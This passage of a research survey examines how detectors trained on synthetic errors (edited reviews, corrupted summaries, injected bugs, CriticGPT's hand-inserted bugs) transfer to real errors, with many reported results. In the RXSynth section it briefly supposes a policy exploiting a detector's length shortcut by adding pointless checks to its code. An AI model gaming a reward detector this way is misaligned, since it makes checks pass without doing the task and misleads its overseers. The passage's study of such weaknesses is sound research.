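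| Training reviews | Linear classifier: originals | Linear classifier: edited | BERT: originals | BERT: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

A linear classifier trained only on original reviews did no better than guessing on edited ones, partly because it had learned to treat "horror" as a negative word and "romantic" as a positive one. Someone who turns a negative review of a horror film into a positive one leaves the word "horror" in place. In the combined data, the word therefore appears about equally often under both labels and no longer helps predict the label.

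The gains carried over to reviews from other sources. Training on the combined data instead of the same number of unedited reviews raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp. Four other kinds of classifier also improved in nearly every comparison.

The NLI results were weaker. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton trained BERT on 8,300 original and edited pairs and compared it with BERT trained on as many unedited pairs. Accuracy on edited test pairs rose from 55.4% to 67.1%, but accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell from 77.8% to 73.5%. The same editing process produced both the training and test edits, so the improvement might not extend beyond edits made that way.

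Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether training on the edited data helps models generalize. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, separately on the same 8,300 pairs, on 8,300 unedited pairs, and on only the 1,700 originals behind the edits. They tested each model on MultiNLI, whose premises come from other kinds of text. The model trained on the edited data did better than the one trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than the one trained on 8,300 unedited pairs. It did worse than both on one diagnostic test, which adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The phrase leaves the correct answer unchanged but misleads a model that associates "not" with contradiction.

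Huang and colleagues point to a lack of variety in the edited set. It contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set, because an edited sentence repeats most of its original. If editing a sentence takes as long as writing a new one, writing a new one is a better use of the time.

### Why edits may teach only what they change

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer another explanation, which is that a model learns from an edit to use the feature that was changed and ignore all others, even informative ones. They derive this for a linear model.

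The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Features a and b are both valid clues to the label, but editors change a and leave b alone. Feature s is a shortcut. Each feature equals the label times a fixed strength, plus independent noise of variance 1, so x_a = μ_a y + noise, and likewise for b and s. The model predicts y as w_a x_a + w_b x_b + w_s x_s, with weights fitted by least squares.

1. Without edited examples, each weight is the feature's strength divided by the same number, 1 + μ_a² + μ_b² + μ_s². The model uses the shortcut as readily as the sound clues, because nothing in the data distinguishes them.
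2. An editor now copies each example and reverses its label from y to −y. To make the new label fit, the editor shifts x_a by −2μ_a y, so its average becomes −μ_a y, as in a real example with label −y. Features b and s stay as they were.
3. In the originals, x_b averages μ_b times the label. In the edited copies, it averages −μ_b times the label. Over both halves the correlation between b and the label is zero, and so is the correlation between s and the label. The correlations of a with b and s cancel in the same way.
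4. Least squares therefore gives w_a = μ_a / (1 + μ_a²) and w_b = w_s = 0.

The edits stopped the model from using the shortcut s, as intended, but also from using the valid clue b. If the editors had changed both a and b, the model would have kept using both and dropped only s.

Editing is worthwhile only if a carries enough of the sound information. Suppose μ_a² + μ_b² = 1 and μ_s² = 1, and let m = μ_a² be the edited share. In the test data the shortcut s is unrelated to the label, so an ideal linear model uses only a and b. The mean squared difference between its predictions and those of the model trained without edits is 1/6, or about 0.17. For the model trained with edits, the difference is (1 − m) / (2(1 + m)), which is 0.30 when m is a quarter and 0.07 when m is three quarters. Editing does harm when m is below one half. Joshi and He put this threshold at about 0.77, but their proof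 leaves out the covariance between the edited and unedited sound features, and including it gives one half.

The pairwise loss for reward models leads to a similar problem. If a reward is linear in its features, any feature with the same value in both answers cancels out of r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻). The loss then has no gradient for that feature's weight, so the weight stays at its initial value. Neural networks are nonlinear and their features can interact, so the argument suggests what may happen in them but doesn't prove it.

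Joshi and He looked for the effect in RoBERTa. They sorted the edited SNLI pairs by type of edit, trained the model on 1,400 examples of one type, and tested it on the others.

| Training data | Accuracy on replaced words | Accuracy on insertions | Accuracy on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
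| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Compared with training on unedited pairs, training on insertions made the model better at insertions but worse at the other two types. Training on whole-phrase replacements, a broader kind of edit, did little harm. The negation test had only 80 examples, so its figures are rough.

The harm was also much smaller when edits made up less of the data. With 7,000 training examples, a tenth of them edits, the model trained with insertions scored 77.3% on negations, the same as the model trained without edits. On yes/no reading questions, where edits were also a small part of the training set, training on word replacements improved accuracy on every other type of edit tested, which the linear argument doesn't predict.

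Accuracy on MultiNLI also rose when Joshi and He added more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed. They found that workers had often used "not" to create contradictions, so the edited data strengthened the old association between the two. This likely explains the poor result on negation.

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, had already used a linear model to reach a more favorable view. They argue that an edit acts like an experiment, changing the features that determine the label while holding the rest fixed. This breaks the link between the label and features that merely happen to correlate with it. If so, corrupting the words that editors choose to change should hurt a model's performance on new kinds of text more than corrupting other words.

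They tested this by replacing words in the training reviews with random ones. When they replaced the words that editors had changed, a linear classifier lost about 11 points on movie reviews and 28.7 on Yelp reviews. When they replaced all the other words, it lost about 10 points on movie reviews but gained 1.5 on Yelp.

This is good evidence that editors pick out informative words, but it doesn't show that the remaining words are uninformative. In the NLI version of the experiment, which used words people had marked as relevant to the label, replacing only the unmarked words still lowered BERT's score on MultiNLI by about five points. Joshi and He accept that the edited words are useful but object that workers edit too few kinds of words.

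Later work mostly tried to widen the range of edits. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call the narrowing "myopia" and add two training constraints to counter it. Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, give a language model naturally occurring text to make its edits more varied, and report better results on unfamiliar data than other augmentation methods. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) replaces minimal edits with freer rewrites for sentiment classification. Automating the edits isn't enough on its own. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues tried four automatic methods of reversing a review's sentiment, and all four left BERT less accurate on Amazon reviews than the same amount of unedited data did.

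### Wrong captions that need no image

The same problem affects tests that pair images with captions. A model is given an image and must choose between a correct caption and a slightly altered one. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that rules for replacing, swapping or shuffling words had produced captions such as "The grass is eating the horse". They tried choosing captions without the image, using one model that rates how plausible a sentence is and another that checks its grammar. On nine of ten tasks, a text-only model beat the best of 17 models built to match images with text.

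To make a better test, Hsieh and colleagues asked ChatGPT for wrong captions that were sensible and fluent, and people removed any that happened to be true of the image. The researchers then balanced what was left:

1. For each pair, subtract the wrong caption's plausibility score from the correct one's, and do the same with the grammar scores.
2. Place the pair on a grid according to these two differences.
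3. Match each cell with the cell where both differences have the opposite sign, and discard pairs at random from the fuller cell until the two are equal.

If 80 pairs fall in one cell and 20 in its opposite, 20 from each are kept. Choosing the more plausible or more grammatical caption is then right only half the time. This removes the two clues the researchers measured, but others may remain.

Some developers had trained image-text models on wrong captions generated by rules and reported large improvements. Hsieh and colleagues found much smaller improvements on the new test. The older tests had probably rewarded those models for recognizing captions made by a rule.

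### Larger language models

*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six leading large language models on programming tasks. When the researchers deleted 90% of a prompt's words, about 85% of the programs still passed the original tests, which suggests that the models recognized the task and reproduced a familiar solution. When the researchers reversed a condition or changed a unit, which changed the task, fewer than half of the models adapted. A descriptive function name accounted for much of this behavior, and hiding it reduced the pass rate by up to 20 points. The study tested how models write code, but a model that checks code for errors could also overlook a small error when it recognizes a familiar problem.

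### Predictions for error detectors

Most of these results come from classifiers far smaller than today's detectors, and pretraining seems to help. In the first table of movie-review results, BERT trained on 1,700 original reviews lost 5 points of accuracy on edited reviews, while the linear classifier lost 29. The predictions that follow may therefore hold less strongly for large models.

Counterfactual augmentation edits examples in both directions, but error injection usually only turns correct examples into flawed ones. Any trace of editing then predicts the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton found that BERT could tell edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy. If all the originals had been positive and all the edited versions negative, that classifier would have scored 77.3% on sentiment without judging sentiment. A detector trained on one-way edits may likewise do well on held-out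 synthetic errors and much worse on natural ones, which carry no trace of editing. Adding harmless edits to some of the correct answers would make the trace less predictive of the label.

Hiding the problem from a detector would be a test equivalent to hiding the premise. In the pens problem, the line 96 − 3 = 93 is wrong only because the shop lost boxes, not pens. A detector that flags such misreadings without seeing the problem must be using some other clue. The test doesn't work for every error, since a detector can tell that 12 × 8 = 98 is false without seeing the problem. Testing on a second generator's errors may not expose shortcuts either. If different language models leave similar patterns in the errors they insert, as they seem to in the hypotheses they write, a detector could learn one model's patterns and still do well on another's errors.

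By the linear argument, the transfer gap should vary by type of error. When a rule changes only a calculation, the correct and flawed solutions interpret the problem in the same way, so the labels contain no information about interpretation. A detector trained on these pairs should become good at finding multiplication errors but may be worse at finding misreadings than one trained on natural errors. Joshi and He's experiments suggest that broader edits or a large share of unedited examples could limit the damage. For a detector, the unedited examples would be labeled natural errors, which developers hoped to avoid paying for.

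BERT's failure on passives suggests a different risk, false alarms. If "by symmetry" appears in the training data only where someone has inserted an error, a detector may reject valid arguments that use the phrase.

Contrast sets could help test for all of this. An expert would take errors a policy made on its own and correct each with the smallest possible change. The detector would get credit only if it flagged the policy's version and accepted the corrected one.

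## Detectors trained on corrupted summaries and injected program bugs

Summarization and bug detection allow a direct test of these predictions, because researchers in both fields have trained detectors on synthetic errors and then run them on real outputs whose errors people had already identified. A summary counts as flawed here if it states something its source article doesn't support.

### FactCC and its rules

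Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) built a detector called FactCC in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. They used rules to alter sentences from CNN and Daily Mail news articles.

| Rule | What it does | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Translates the sentence into another language and back | "has now decided to recall some 200 badges" becomes "has now decided to recall about 200 badges" | Correct |
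| Entity swap | Replaces a name with another name from the article | "coach Guy Luzon" becomes "coach Bordeaux" | Incorrect |
| Number swap | Replaces a number or date with another from the article | "$12.6million" becomes "$3.45million" | Incorrect |
| Pronoun swap | Replaces a pronoun with another of the same grammatical kind | "his estranged wife" becomes "your estranged wife" | Incorrect |
| Negation | Adds or removes "not" | "Snow was predicted" becomes "Snow wasn't predicted" | Incorrect |
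| Noise | Repeats or deletes random words | "Snow was was predicted" | Unchanged |

Kryściński and colleagues added noise, such as repeated words, to both correct and incorrect sentences without changing their labels. Summarization models sometimes produce this kind of noise, and the researchers wanted the detector to tolerate it. They trained BERT on about a million examples, half of them incorrect, to judge whether an article supports a given sentence.

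The researchers labeled 503 sentences written by ten summarization models as a test set. FactCC's balanced accuracy was 74%. BERT trained instead on human-written sentence pairs from natural language inference or fact-checking scored about 52%, barely better than guessing. So the rule-made errors were far more useful than human-written data for a related task. But the test set contains only 62 flawed sentences, so misclassifying one more of them lowers balanced accuracy by 0.8 points.

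Most of FactCC's mistakes involved violations of common sense, which are easy for people to spot but hard to write a rule for. Other real errors combine details that don't belong together. In one article, police say Nyia Parler left her quadriplegic son in the woods. A model's summary attaches her name and age to the son. Every detail in the summary comes from the article, and no single swapped word accounts for the mistake.

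### Why the gap was larger for BBC summaries

FactCC is less accurate on real summaries than on synthetic ones. Goyal and Durrett made this comparison with three detectors. The first classifies the summary as a whole. The second checks every pair of grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object, and rejects the summary if it finds any link that the article does not support. The third also checks links, but its training labels cover only whole summaries, so it must infer which links are wrong.

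They trained each detector on summaries altered by FactCC's rules, separately for CNN/Daily Mail and for XSum, a set of BBC articles whose opening sentences serve as the summaries. For XSum, they also trained the detectors on 2,000 real summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Detector | CNN/Daily Mail: synthetic errors | CNN/Daily Mail: real errors | XSum: synthetic errors | XSum: real errors | XSum: real errors, after training on human labels |
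|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole summary | 96.4% | 72.3% | 96.1% | 50.9% | 65.6% |
| Word links | 95.4% | 76.7% | 94.3% | 51.2% | 78.7% |
| Word links, summary labels only | 94.8% | 75.2% | 95.3% | 53.6% | 70.9% |

On XSum, detectors that were almost perfect on the synthetic errors performed at about chance on the real ones. Training on the 2,000 human-labeled summaries worked much better than training on roughly 50,000 synthetic ones. The detail of the labels also mattered, since the human labels improved the detector that could learn from the marked words by 13 points more than they improved the one that judged whole summaries.

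Goyal and Durrett attribute the difference between the two collections to the types of error in each. They call an error intrinsic if it misuses information from the article and extrinsic if it adds information that isn't there. Only 14% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries they examined contained an error, and most of those errors were intrinsic. They usually arose when a model shortened or merged sentences. One summary, for instance, said two Delaware boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in a hospital after a trip there. On XSum, 60% of the errors made by BART, a strong summarization model at the time, were extrinsic. FactCC's swaps take their names and numbers from the article itself, so training on them gives a detector few examples of invented details.

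Wrong labels probably contributed to the failure on XSum too. XSum's reference summaries are the opening sentences of BBC articles, which often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Goyal and Durrett cite an estimate that about 75% of these summaries contain something the article doesn't support. The corruption rules treat every reference summary as correct, so most of the detector's clean training examples contain unsupported details labeled "correct," and better corruption rules wouldn't change that. Unsupported details are also the models' most common error.

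Generating errors with a paraphrasing model didn't help on XSum either. Goyal and Durrett had the model rewrite reference summaries and kept its tenth-ranked output, on the theory that less likely outputs contain typical model mistakes. Detectors trained on these outputs scored between 51.6% and 54.2% on real XSum errors. On CNN/Daily Mail, they scored a few points lower than detectors trained on errors generated by FactCC's rules.

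Training on human-labeled errors from a different dataset can work worse than training on synthetic errors from the same one. Detectors trained on human-labeled XSum summaries scored at most 55.9% on CNN/Daily Mail, while the best detector trained on synthetic CNN/Daily Mail errors scored 76.7%. Within XSum, detectors trained on natural errors also worked well on summaries from models left out of the training data. When Goyal and Durrett excluded a model's summaries from training, accuracy on that model's summaries rose slightly for three models and fell slightly for the fourth. All four models had learned from the same data, which may be why they made similar mistakes.

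During training, accuracy on held-out synthetic errors rose steadily while accuracy on real CNN/Daily Mail summaries jumped up and down. Developers who have no labeled natural errors therefore can't use a synthetic test set to choose which version of the detector to keep.

Even an imperfect detector can improve a policy when it is used cautiously. Goyal and Durrett ran their best detector over XSum's reference summaries and trained a summarization model to ignore the words it flagged. Measured by the same detector, the share of the model's summaries containing an error fell from 74.0% to 61.4%. Human judges, who read summaries of 50 articles, found a smaller drop, from 62.6% to 53.5%. Goyal and Durrett used the detector only to filter the training data, not to reward the summarization model.

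### Repairing summaries

A model that repairs errors has to locate them first, so it offers another test of transfer. *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) trained BART to restore CNN/Daily Mail summaries with a swapped entity, number, date or pronoun. The researchers chose these error types because they were the most common in 100 real summaries they inspected. They corrupted 30% of the training summaries to match an estimate of how often real ones contain errors, then tested the corrector on new corruptions and on the 503 real sentences from the FactCC test.

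| | New artificial errors | Real summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed summaries it changed | 95% | 19 of 62 (31%) |
| Flawed summaries it repaired | 62% | 11 of 62 (18%) |
| Correct summaries it changed | 26% | 39 of 441 (9%) |

The researchers counted an artificial error as repaired only if the result matched the original word for word, but they accepted any consistent wording for real summaries. The actual drop in repairs is therefore probably larger than the table shows. The drop in detection looks less severe given the last row, which shows that the corrector edited real summaries less often whether or not they were flawed.

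One of the corrector's failures shows why single-word swaps are poor training. A model had written that "147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition". According to the article, an attack killed 147 people, 142 of them students, and 19 of the injured were in critical condition. The corrector changed 147 to 19 but left "142 students" unchanged. It had learned to replace one wrong item, but this summary had merged two facts.

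Cao and colleagues' list of common errors also seems to conflict with Goyal and Durrett's finding that most errors on CNN/Daily Mail concern events, but the two may partly describe the same mistakes. If a summary names the wrong person as the victim of an attack, one researcher can call it a wrong entity and another a wrong account of the event. A designer who reads that entity errors are common and writes a rule that swaps names at random will produce entity errors, but they may not resemble the ones summarization models make.

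### Errors written by language models

Two projects from 2022 replaced the rules with language models. In *FALSESUM*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) removed phrases from a reference summary and trained a model to fill the gaps using a shuffled list of phrases from the article and the summary. To produce errors, they took the right phrases off the list, so the model had to fill the gaps with something else. In one example, "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" became "Many of the children face federal fraud charges". For extrinsic errors, they trained the model to invent a phrase that wasn't on the list.

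They added 100,000 of these examples to MultiNLI and trained RoBERTa on the result. Its average score on four sets of real summaries was 74.2, compared with 69.0 when they used the same number of examples from FactCC's rules and 51.4 when they used MultiNLI alone. The advantage over the rules was almost 10 points on the FactCC test summaries but only 1.5 on another benchmark, QAGS.

Utama and colleagues also ran a version of the premise-blind test, training RoBERTa to tell correct summaries from incorrect ones by their wording alone, with the article hidden. Its accuracy was 82.2% on FactCC's training data and 69.4% on their own, compared with about 50% for guessing on either. A detector could therefore learn a good deal from FactCC's data without checking summaries against the article, and could still learn something this way from the newer data, though less.

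On real summaries, the model trained on FactCC's examples relied on another shortcut. It tended to accept summaries that copied most of their wording from the article, and its accuracy on one such group was close to 50%. The model trained on the newer examples did better on these summaries, even though its training labels were noisier. A manual check found that 14% of the intended intrinsic errors and 19% of the extrinsic ones weren't errors.

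Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization via Post-Editing*, applied a similar idea to correcting errors in summaries. They hid a phrase in a reference summary, had a language model propose replacements, and used the candidates it ranked fifth to fifteenth as errors. They then compared their corrector with an older one by Cao and colleagues on XSum summaries written by BART. FactCC accepted 21.9% of the summaries before editing, 7.0% after the older corrector edited them and 23.9% after the new one did. A second automatic detector scored all three versions at about 20%.

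This is weak evidence because both detectors used for scoring were trained on synthetic errors. If the scores are roughly right, the benefit depended heavily on the policy. The new corrector raised the second detector's score by between 25 and 34 points on summaries by four older XSum models, but by only 0.1 points on BART's summaries.

### Hallucination detectors since 2025

Developers still train detectors this way, now usually to find hallucinations, meaning content that the source or the evidence doesn't support. Large language models now create the errors, replacing rules. For *HAD* (2025), GPT-4o altered correct outputs from many tasks, following a definition and three examples of each type of hallucination. GPT-4o then checked the altered outputs against a list of criteria, and 82.3% passed, leaving about 90,000 examples.

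More fluent synthetic errors don't necessarily take the same form as real ones. Detectors for machine translation have been trained on passages that a language model corrupted and rebuilt. The work reviewed in *Fact over Fiction* sorts real translation hallucinations into outputs that get stuck in repetition and outputs that are largely or wholly unrelated to the source. Altering a few words of a good translation produces neither. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) also argues that a fixed generator keeps making errors of the same pattern, which soon become easy for the detector to catch.

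The most favorable recent result is on detecting errors in peer reviews. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to insert false claims into human-written reviews of machine-learning papers, such as a wrong number or a complaint that a paper lacks a baseline it does include. Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned to find the altered reviews, reached an F1 of 0.90 on synthetic test data, compared with 0.68 for GPT-5.2 without fine-tuning. When other language models inserted the test errors, F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, though the detector could still be relying on clues that all of the generators share.

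Lin and colleagues then checked 1,161 unaltered NeurIPS reviews by hand and found 20 false claims. A detector trained only on synthetic errors in reviews from a different conference flagged all 20. With so few cases, its true recall could be as low as about 86%. It also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the clean reviews. If the 20 claims were in 20 different reviews, that is about 252 false alarms, and about 7% of the reviews it flagged contained a false claim.

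That low precision is mostly due to the rarity of the errors, but a false alarm rate of 22% is high in itself. Lin and colleagues found that some false alarms occurred where a reviewer had quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper. Another cause may be that they built the dataset only from reviews that agreed closely with the area chair's summary, so the detector had little training on ordinary, messier reviews. The errors it found were made by people, so the test doesn't show how well it would work on reviews written by a language model.

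Transfer was weaker for images. *HalluGen* (2025) describes a small network trained to find false details that image-restoration models had added. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a flawed image as more suspicious than a clean one, was 0.91 on synthetic details that contradicted the original measurement, 0.77 on synthetic details consistent with it, and 0.73 on real outputs. The network learned something useful about real errors, but it did best on synthetic errors that comparison with the input could expose.

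### Mutation testing

Software engineers have used artificial errors for longer. In mutation testing, they make many small changes to a program, called mutants, and count how many its tests catch. The count is useful only if tests that catch mutants also catch real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues checked this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), using 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after the researchers accounted for how much of the code each suite ran. About 73% of the real faults were coupled to mutants, meaning that tests able to expose the fault also caught mutants.

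This supports using mutants to rank test suites, but it is weaker evidence for training detectors on them. A detector can learn to flag mutants because the changes look unnatural, whereas a test only runs the program and compares the result with the expected one.

Language models can leave even more obvious traces than rules do. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) describes bugs that GPT-4 inserted for an existing benchmark. Some had a comment that read "Here is the bug", and in one case GPT-4 set a variable to the text "bug introduction". A detector trained on many such examples could do well by searching for the word "bug".

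### Training on injected bugs, then on real ones

The classifier that He and colleagues trained on injected variable misuses missed most of the real ones, and nearly all of its alarms were false when the test included a realistic amount of correct code. Performance also dropped sharply with a different kind of network, and even with training bugs from BugLab, a system that learns which bugs to inject while its detector learns to find them.

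To address this, He and colleagues trained the detector in two phases. It first learned from about 150,000 correct functions and a buggy copy of each. Because the two versions differ by only a word or so, training included a penalty for representing them too similarly. In the second phase, the detector learned from real bugs found in the history of GitHub projects, together with all the correct functions from the same projects, so only a tiny share of the functions were buggy.

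With so few bugs, a detector could reduce its loss simply by becoming ever more certain that correct functions are correct. He and colleagues therefore used the focal loss,

L = −(1 − p)² log p,

where p is the probability the detector assigns to the right label. The factor (1 − p)² shrinks the contribution of easy examples. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.01 when p is 0.9, so training concentrates on the functions the detector is unsure about.

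They compared this method with four alternatives on real bugs in repositories the detectors hadn't seen, keeping a realistic share of correct code. The most important control, in the fourth row, has the same two phases and the same scarcity of bugs in the second phase, but uses synthetic bugs instead of real ones.

| Training data | Variable misuse: precision | Variable misuse: recall | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: recall |
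|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic bugs only | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| Real bugs only | 0% | 0% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
| Both, mixed together | 5.7% | 24.1% | 13.0% | 41.5% |
| Synthetic bugs in both phases | 35.6% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Synthetic bugs, then real bugs | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

The control separates two things the second phase teaches, how rare bugs are and what real ones look like. Making synthetic bugs rare raised precision on variable misuse from 3.4% to 35.6%, because the detector learned to raise fewer alarms, but it also cut recall to 6.3%. Replacing the synthetic bugs with real ones then nearly doubled precision and more than doubled recall. For wrong operators, such as `<` in place of `<=`, the real bugs raised recall from 5.9% to 44.0%. Bug frequency can't explain that improvement, since both versions had the same ratio of buggy to correct functions.

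The synthetic bugs were still necessary, because the detector trained only on real variable misuses labeled every function as correct. Mixing the two kinds in a single training phase didn't work well either, since the synthetic bugs outnumbered the real ones by more than 200 to 1.

The test set contained 336 real variable misuses among almost 62,000 functions. The detector trained only on synthetic bugs found 119 of them, with roughly 3,350 false alarms. The two-phase detector found 46, with 25 false alarms. A programmer would much prefer the two-phase detector's list, even though it misses 290 of the bugs.

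Some of the lost recall comes from the detector's threshold. He and colleagues also measured average precision, which covers all thresholds, and the two-phase detector's was three to four times as high as that of the detectors trained on synthetic or mixed data. It ranks suspicious functions better but, at its default setting, reports only those near the top. Its average precision on variable misuse was only about 21%, though, compared with 40% for wrong operators, so no threshold would give both high precision and high recall.

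How well the remedy works also depends on the underlying model. He and colleagues' detector started from CuBERT, a model pretrained on a large amount of code. A graph neural network without that pretraining found only 4 of the 336 variable misuses after the same two phases. For wrong operators, this network's recall after the second phase was 32.2% when the first phase used BugLab's bugs and 11.8% when it used random ones, and precision was also higher with BugLab's bugs. So more realistic injected bugs can help when training on real bugs follows, even though they didn't close the gap by themselves.

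Training on real bug fixes can also mislead a detector, because developers' fixes don't always correct bugs. He and colleagues ran their detectors on other open-source projects and inspected 100 random warnings of each type. For variable misuse, 50 were bugs, 10 were lesser code quality problems and 40 were false alarms. For wrong operators, only 6 were bugs and 80 were quality issues, most of them breaches of a Python convention about when to write `==` and when to write `is`. Developers had often corrected such breaches in the project histories, so the training data included them as bugs. When the researchers filtered out these warnings, 37 of 100 were bugs.

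Sonwane and colleagues found a similar result for agents that repair code. Fine-tuning a model on repairs of bugs that a coding agent had introduced by accident gave 2% better results than using deliberately inserted bugs, with half as many examples. The study tested fixing bugs rather than detecting them.

### A shortcut that works on real bugs

A detector can also transfer to real bugs without learning much about what a bug is. For *RXSynth*, researchers collected 170 real Java methods that crashed with a common runtime error, each with the developer's repair. They showed Claude Opus 4.7 one or two of these pairs at a time and had it write new pairs with the same kind of mistake, producing 4,275 synthetic pairs. They trained two small code models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, on the synthetic pairs to pick out the buggy version, then tested both on the real pairs.

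Both models did better than chance on bugs they had never seen. CodeBERT was right 70.4% of the time and CodeT5 74.8%. But a simple untrained rule, which calls the longer version the repaired one, was right 84.7% of the time. Developers often fix a crash by adding a check, so the repair had more tokens than the buggy code in 78.8% of the pairs. The two were the same length in another 11.8%, for which the rule gets half credit.

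On the 36 pairs where the repair didn't lengthen the code, CodeBERT scored 54.2% and CodeT5 50.0%, neither distinguishable from guessing. GPT-5.5 scored 94.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 97.2% on the same pairs without any training on the synthetic data, so the pairs contained enough information to tell the versions apart. The small models had apparently learned mostly from the increase in code length. They also read at most 512 tokens, which cut off part of the code in 72% of the real pairs. On the 48 pairs that fit within this limit, CodeBERT scored 86.7% and the length rule 87.5%.

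The clues in FactCC's data came from how the researchers made the errors, so those clues tended to fail on real summaries. Length, by contrast, predicts the label in both synthetic and real pairs, so a transfer test can't expose a detector that uses it as a shortcut. A small transfer gap may only mean that both sets contain the same clue. The length rule would stop working if a policy learned to add pointless checks to its code. Subsets like the 36 pairs are one way to find such a weakness before training a policy against the detector.

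Before testing on a real bug, *RXSynth* also removed from the training data every synthetic pair that Claude had written with that bug as an example. In a related experiment, where a random forest judged one method at a time, skipping this step raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.83, even though the closest synthetic method shared less than half of its five-token sequences with a real one. A developer who generates training errors from a handful of known failures and then tests on those same failures could easily mistake the higher score for transfer.

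That single-method task is closer to what a reward model does, since reward models usually score one answer without seeing a corrected version. With the overlap removed, seven kinds of classifier trained on the synthetic data had AUCs between 0.55 and 0.61. A random forest trained on real pairs reached only about 0.64, so the use of synthetic data doesn't explain most of the weak performance. GPT-5.5 flagged 97.6% of the buggy methods but accepted only 41.2% of the repaired ones. Its overall accuracy was 69.4%, far below its near-perfect score when it could compare the two versions. Some of these bugs may be impossible to judge without the surrounding program, such as when a crash depends on whether another method can return an empty value.

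## Critics trained on bugs that people inserted

Most of the synthetic errors described so far came from rules or language models. For CriticGPT, OpenAI paid programmers to insert bugs by hand, and the critic trained on them also did well on bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own. This is the strongest evidence that inserted errors can train a useful detector, though the study also gives reasons for caution.

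### Tampering

McAleese and colleagues call their procedure tampering. It starts from real programming questions and the code ChatGPT wrote in reply.

1. A contractor edits the code to add a subtle bug. In one example, the original code creates n separate empty lists with `[[] for _ in range(n)]`. The contractor changes this to `[[]] * n`, which repeats a single list n times, so a change to one list appears in all of them.
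2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it in code review.
3. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code three times. If it finds the bug every time, the contractor should try a trickier one.
4. The contractor rates four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one based on their own description. The questions include whether a critique points out the inserted bug, whether it misses other serious problems and whether it reports problems that don't exist.

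Random rules have no equivalent of step 3, which discards bugs that the critic always catches. OpenAI didn't enforce this step strictly, but it still made the bugs noticeably harder for both researchers and critics to find. The team also twice replaced the critic used for this check, so contractors had to get bugs past ChatGPT at first and later past an early CriticGPT.

To check for obvious traces of editing, the researchers trained classifiers to tell tampered code from untampered code. Small models did poorly at this, so the edits probably left no obvious traces. Larger models did better, but they may have been detecting the bugs rather than traces of editing.

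The ratings trained a reward model to predict which critiques people would prefer, and reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. At test time, CriticGPT also searches over 28 samples for each answer and picks the critique with the highest value of

reward model score + c × number of quoted passages.

Since each quoted passage comes with a comment, a larger c favors longer critiques, which find more bugs but also contain more false alarms. The standard setting produced about four comments per critique.

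### Results on inserted and natural bugs

The researchers kept the inserted test bugs out of the training data. They took the natural test bugs from ChatGPT answers that a rater had scored low and in which the rater had pointed out a clear problem.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of inserted bugs to human ones more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers did. Even without the search, CriticGPT caught as many inserted bugs as an ordinary ChatGPT model would have caught with about 30 times as much pretraining compute, according to a rough extrapolation.

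On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. The researchers warn that style also affects preferences, so these rates are weaker evidence of detection than recall would be. CriticGPT's critiques contained many more invented problems than human critiques did, though fewer than ChatGPT's.

The best evidence of transfer comes from a more closely matched comparison, with a model trained on ordinary ChatGPT data using a similar training length and settings. Even without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on the natural bugs. Most of CriticGPT's training data came from tampering, so what it learned from inserted bugs carried over to natural ones.

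Critics trained without the tampered data did much worse on both test sets, according to GPT-4, which stood in for the human raters. This doesn't show that inserted bugs are better training material than natural ones, because the unaltered answers often contained no serious bug, and when they did, the contractors rating the critiques had no description of it. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the missing descriptions explain the result, because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they didn't know the bug, and that made for a worse reward model. If so, tampering may help mainly by telling raters what to look for. A fairer comparison would train one critic on inserted bugs and another on natural bugs that someone had already described.

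### Errors the critic stopped reporting

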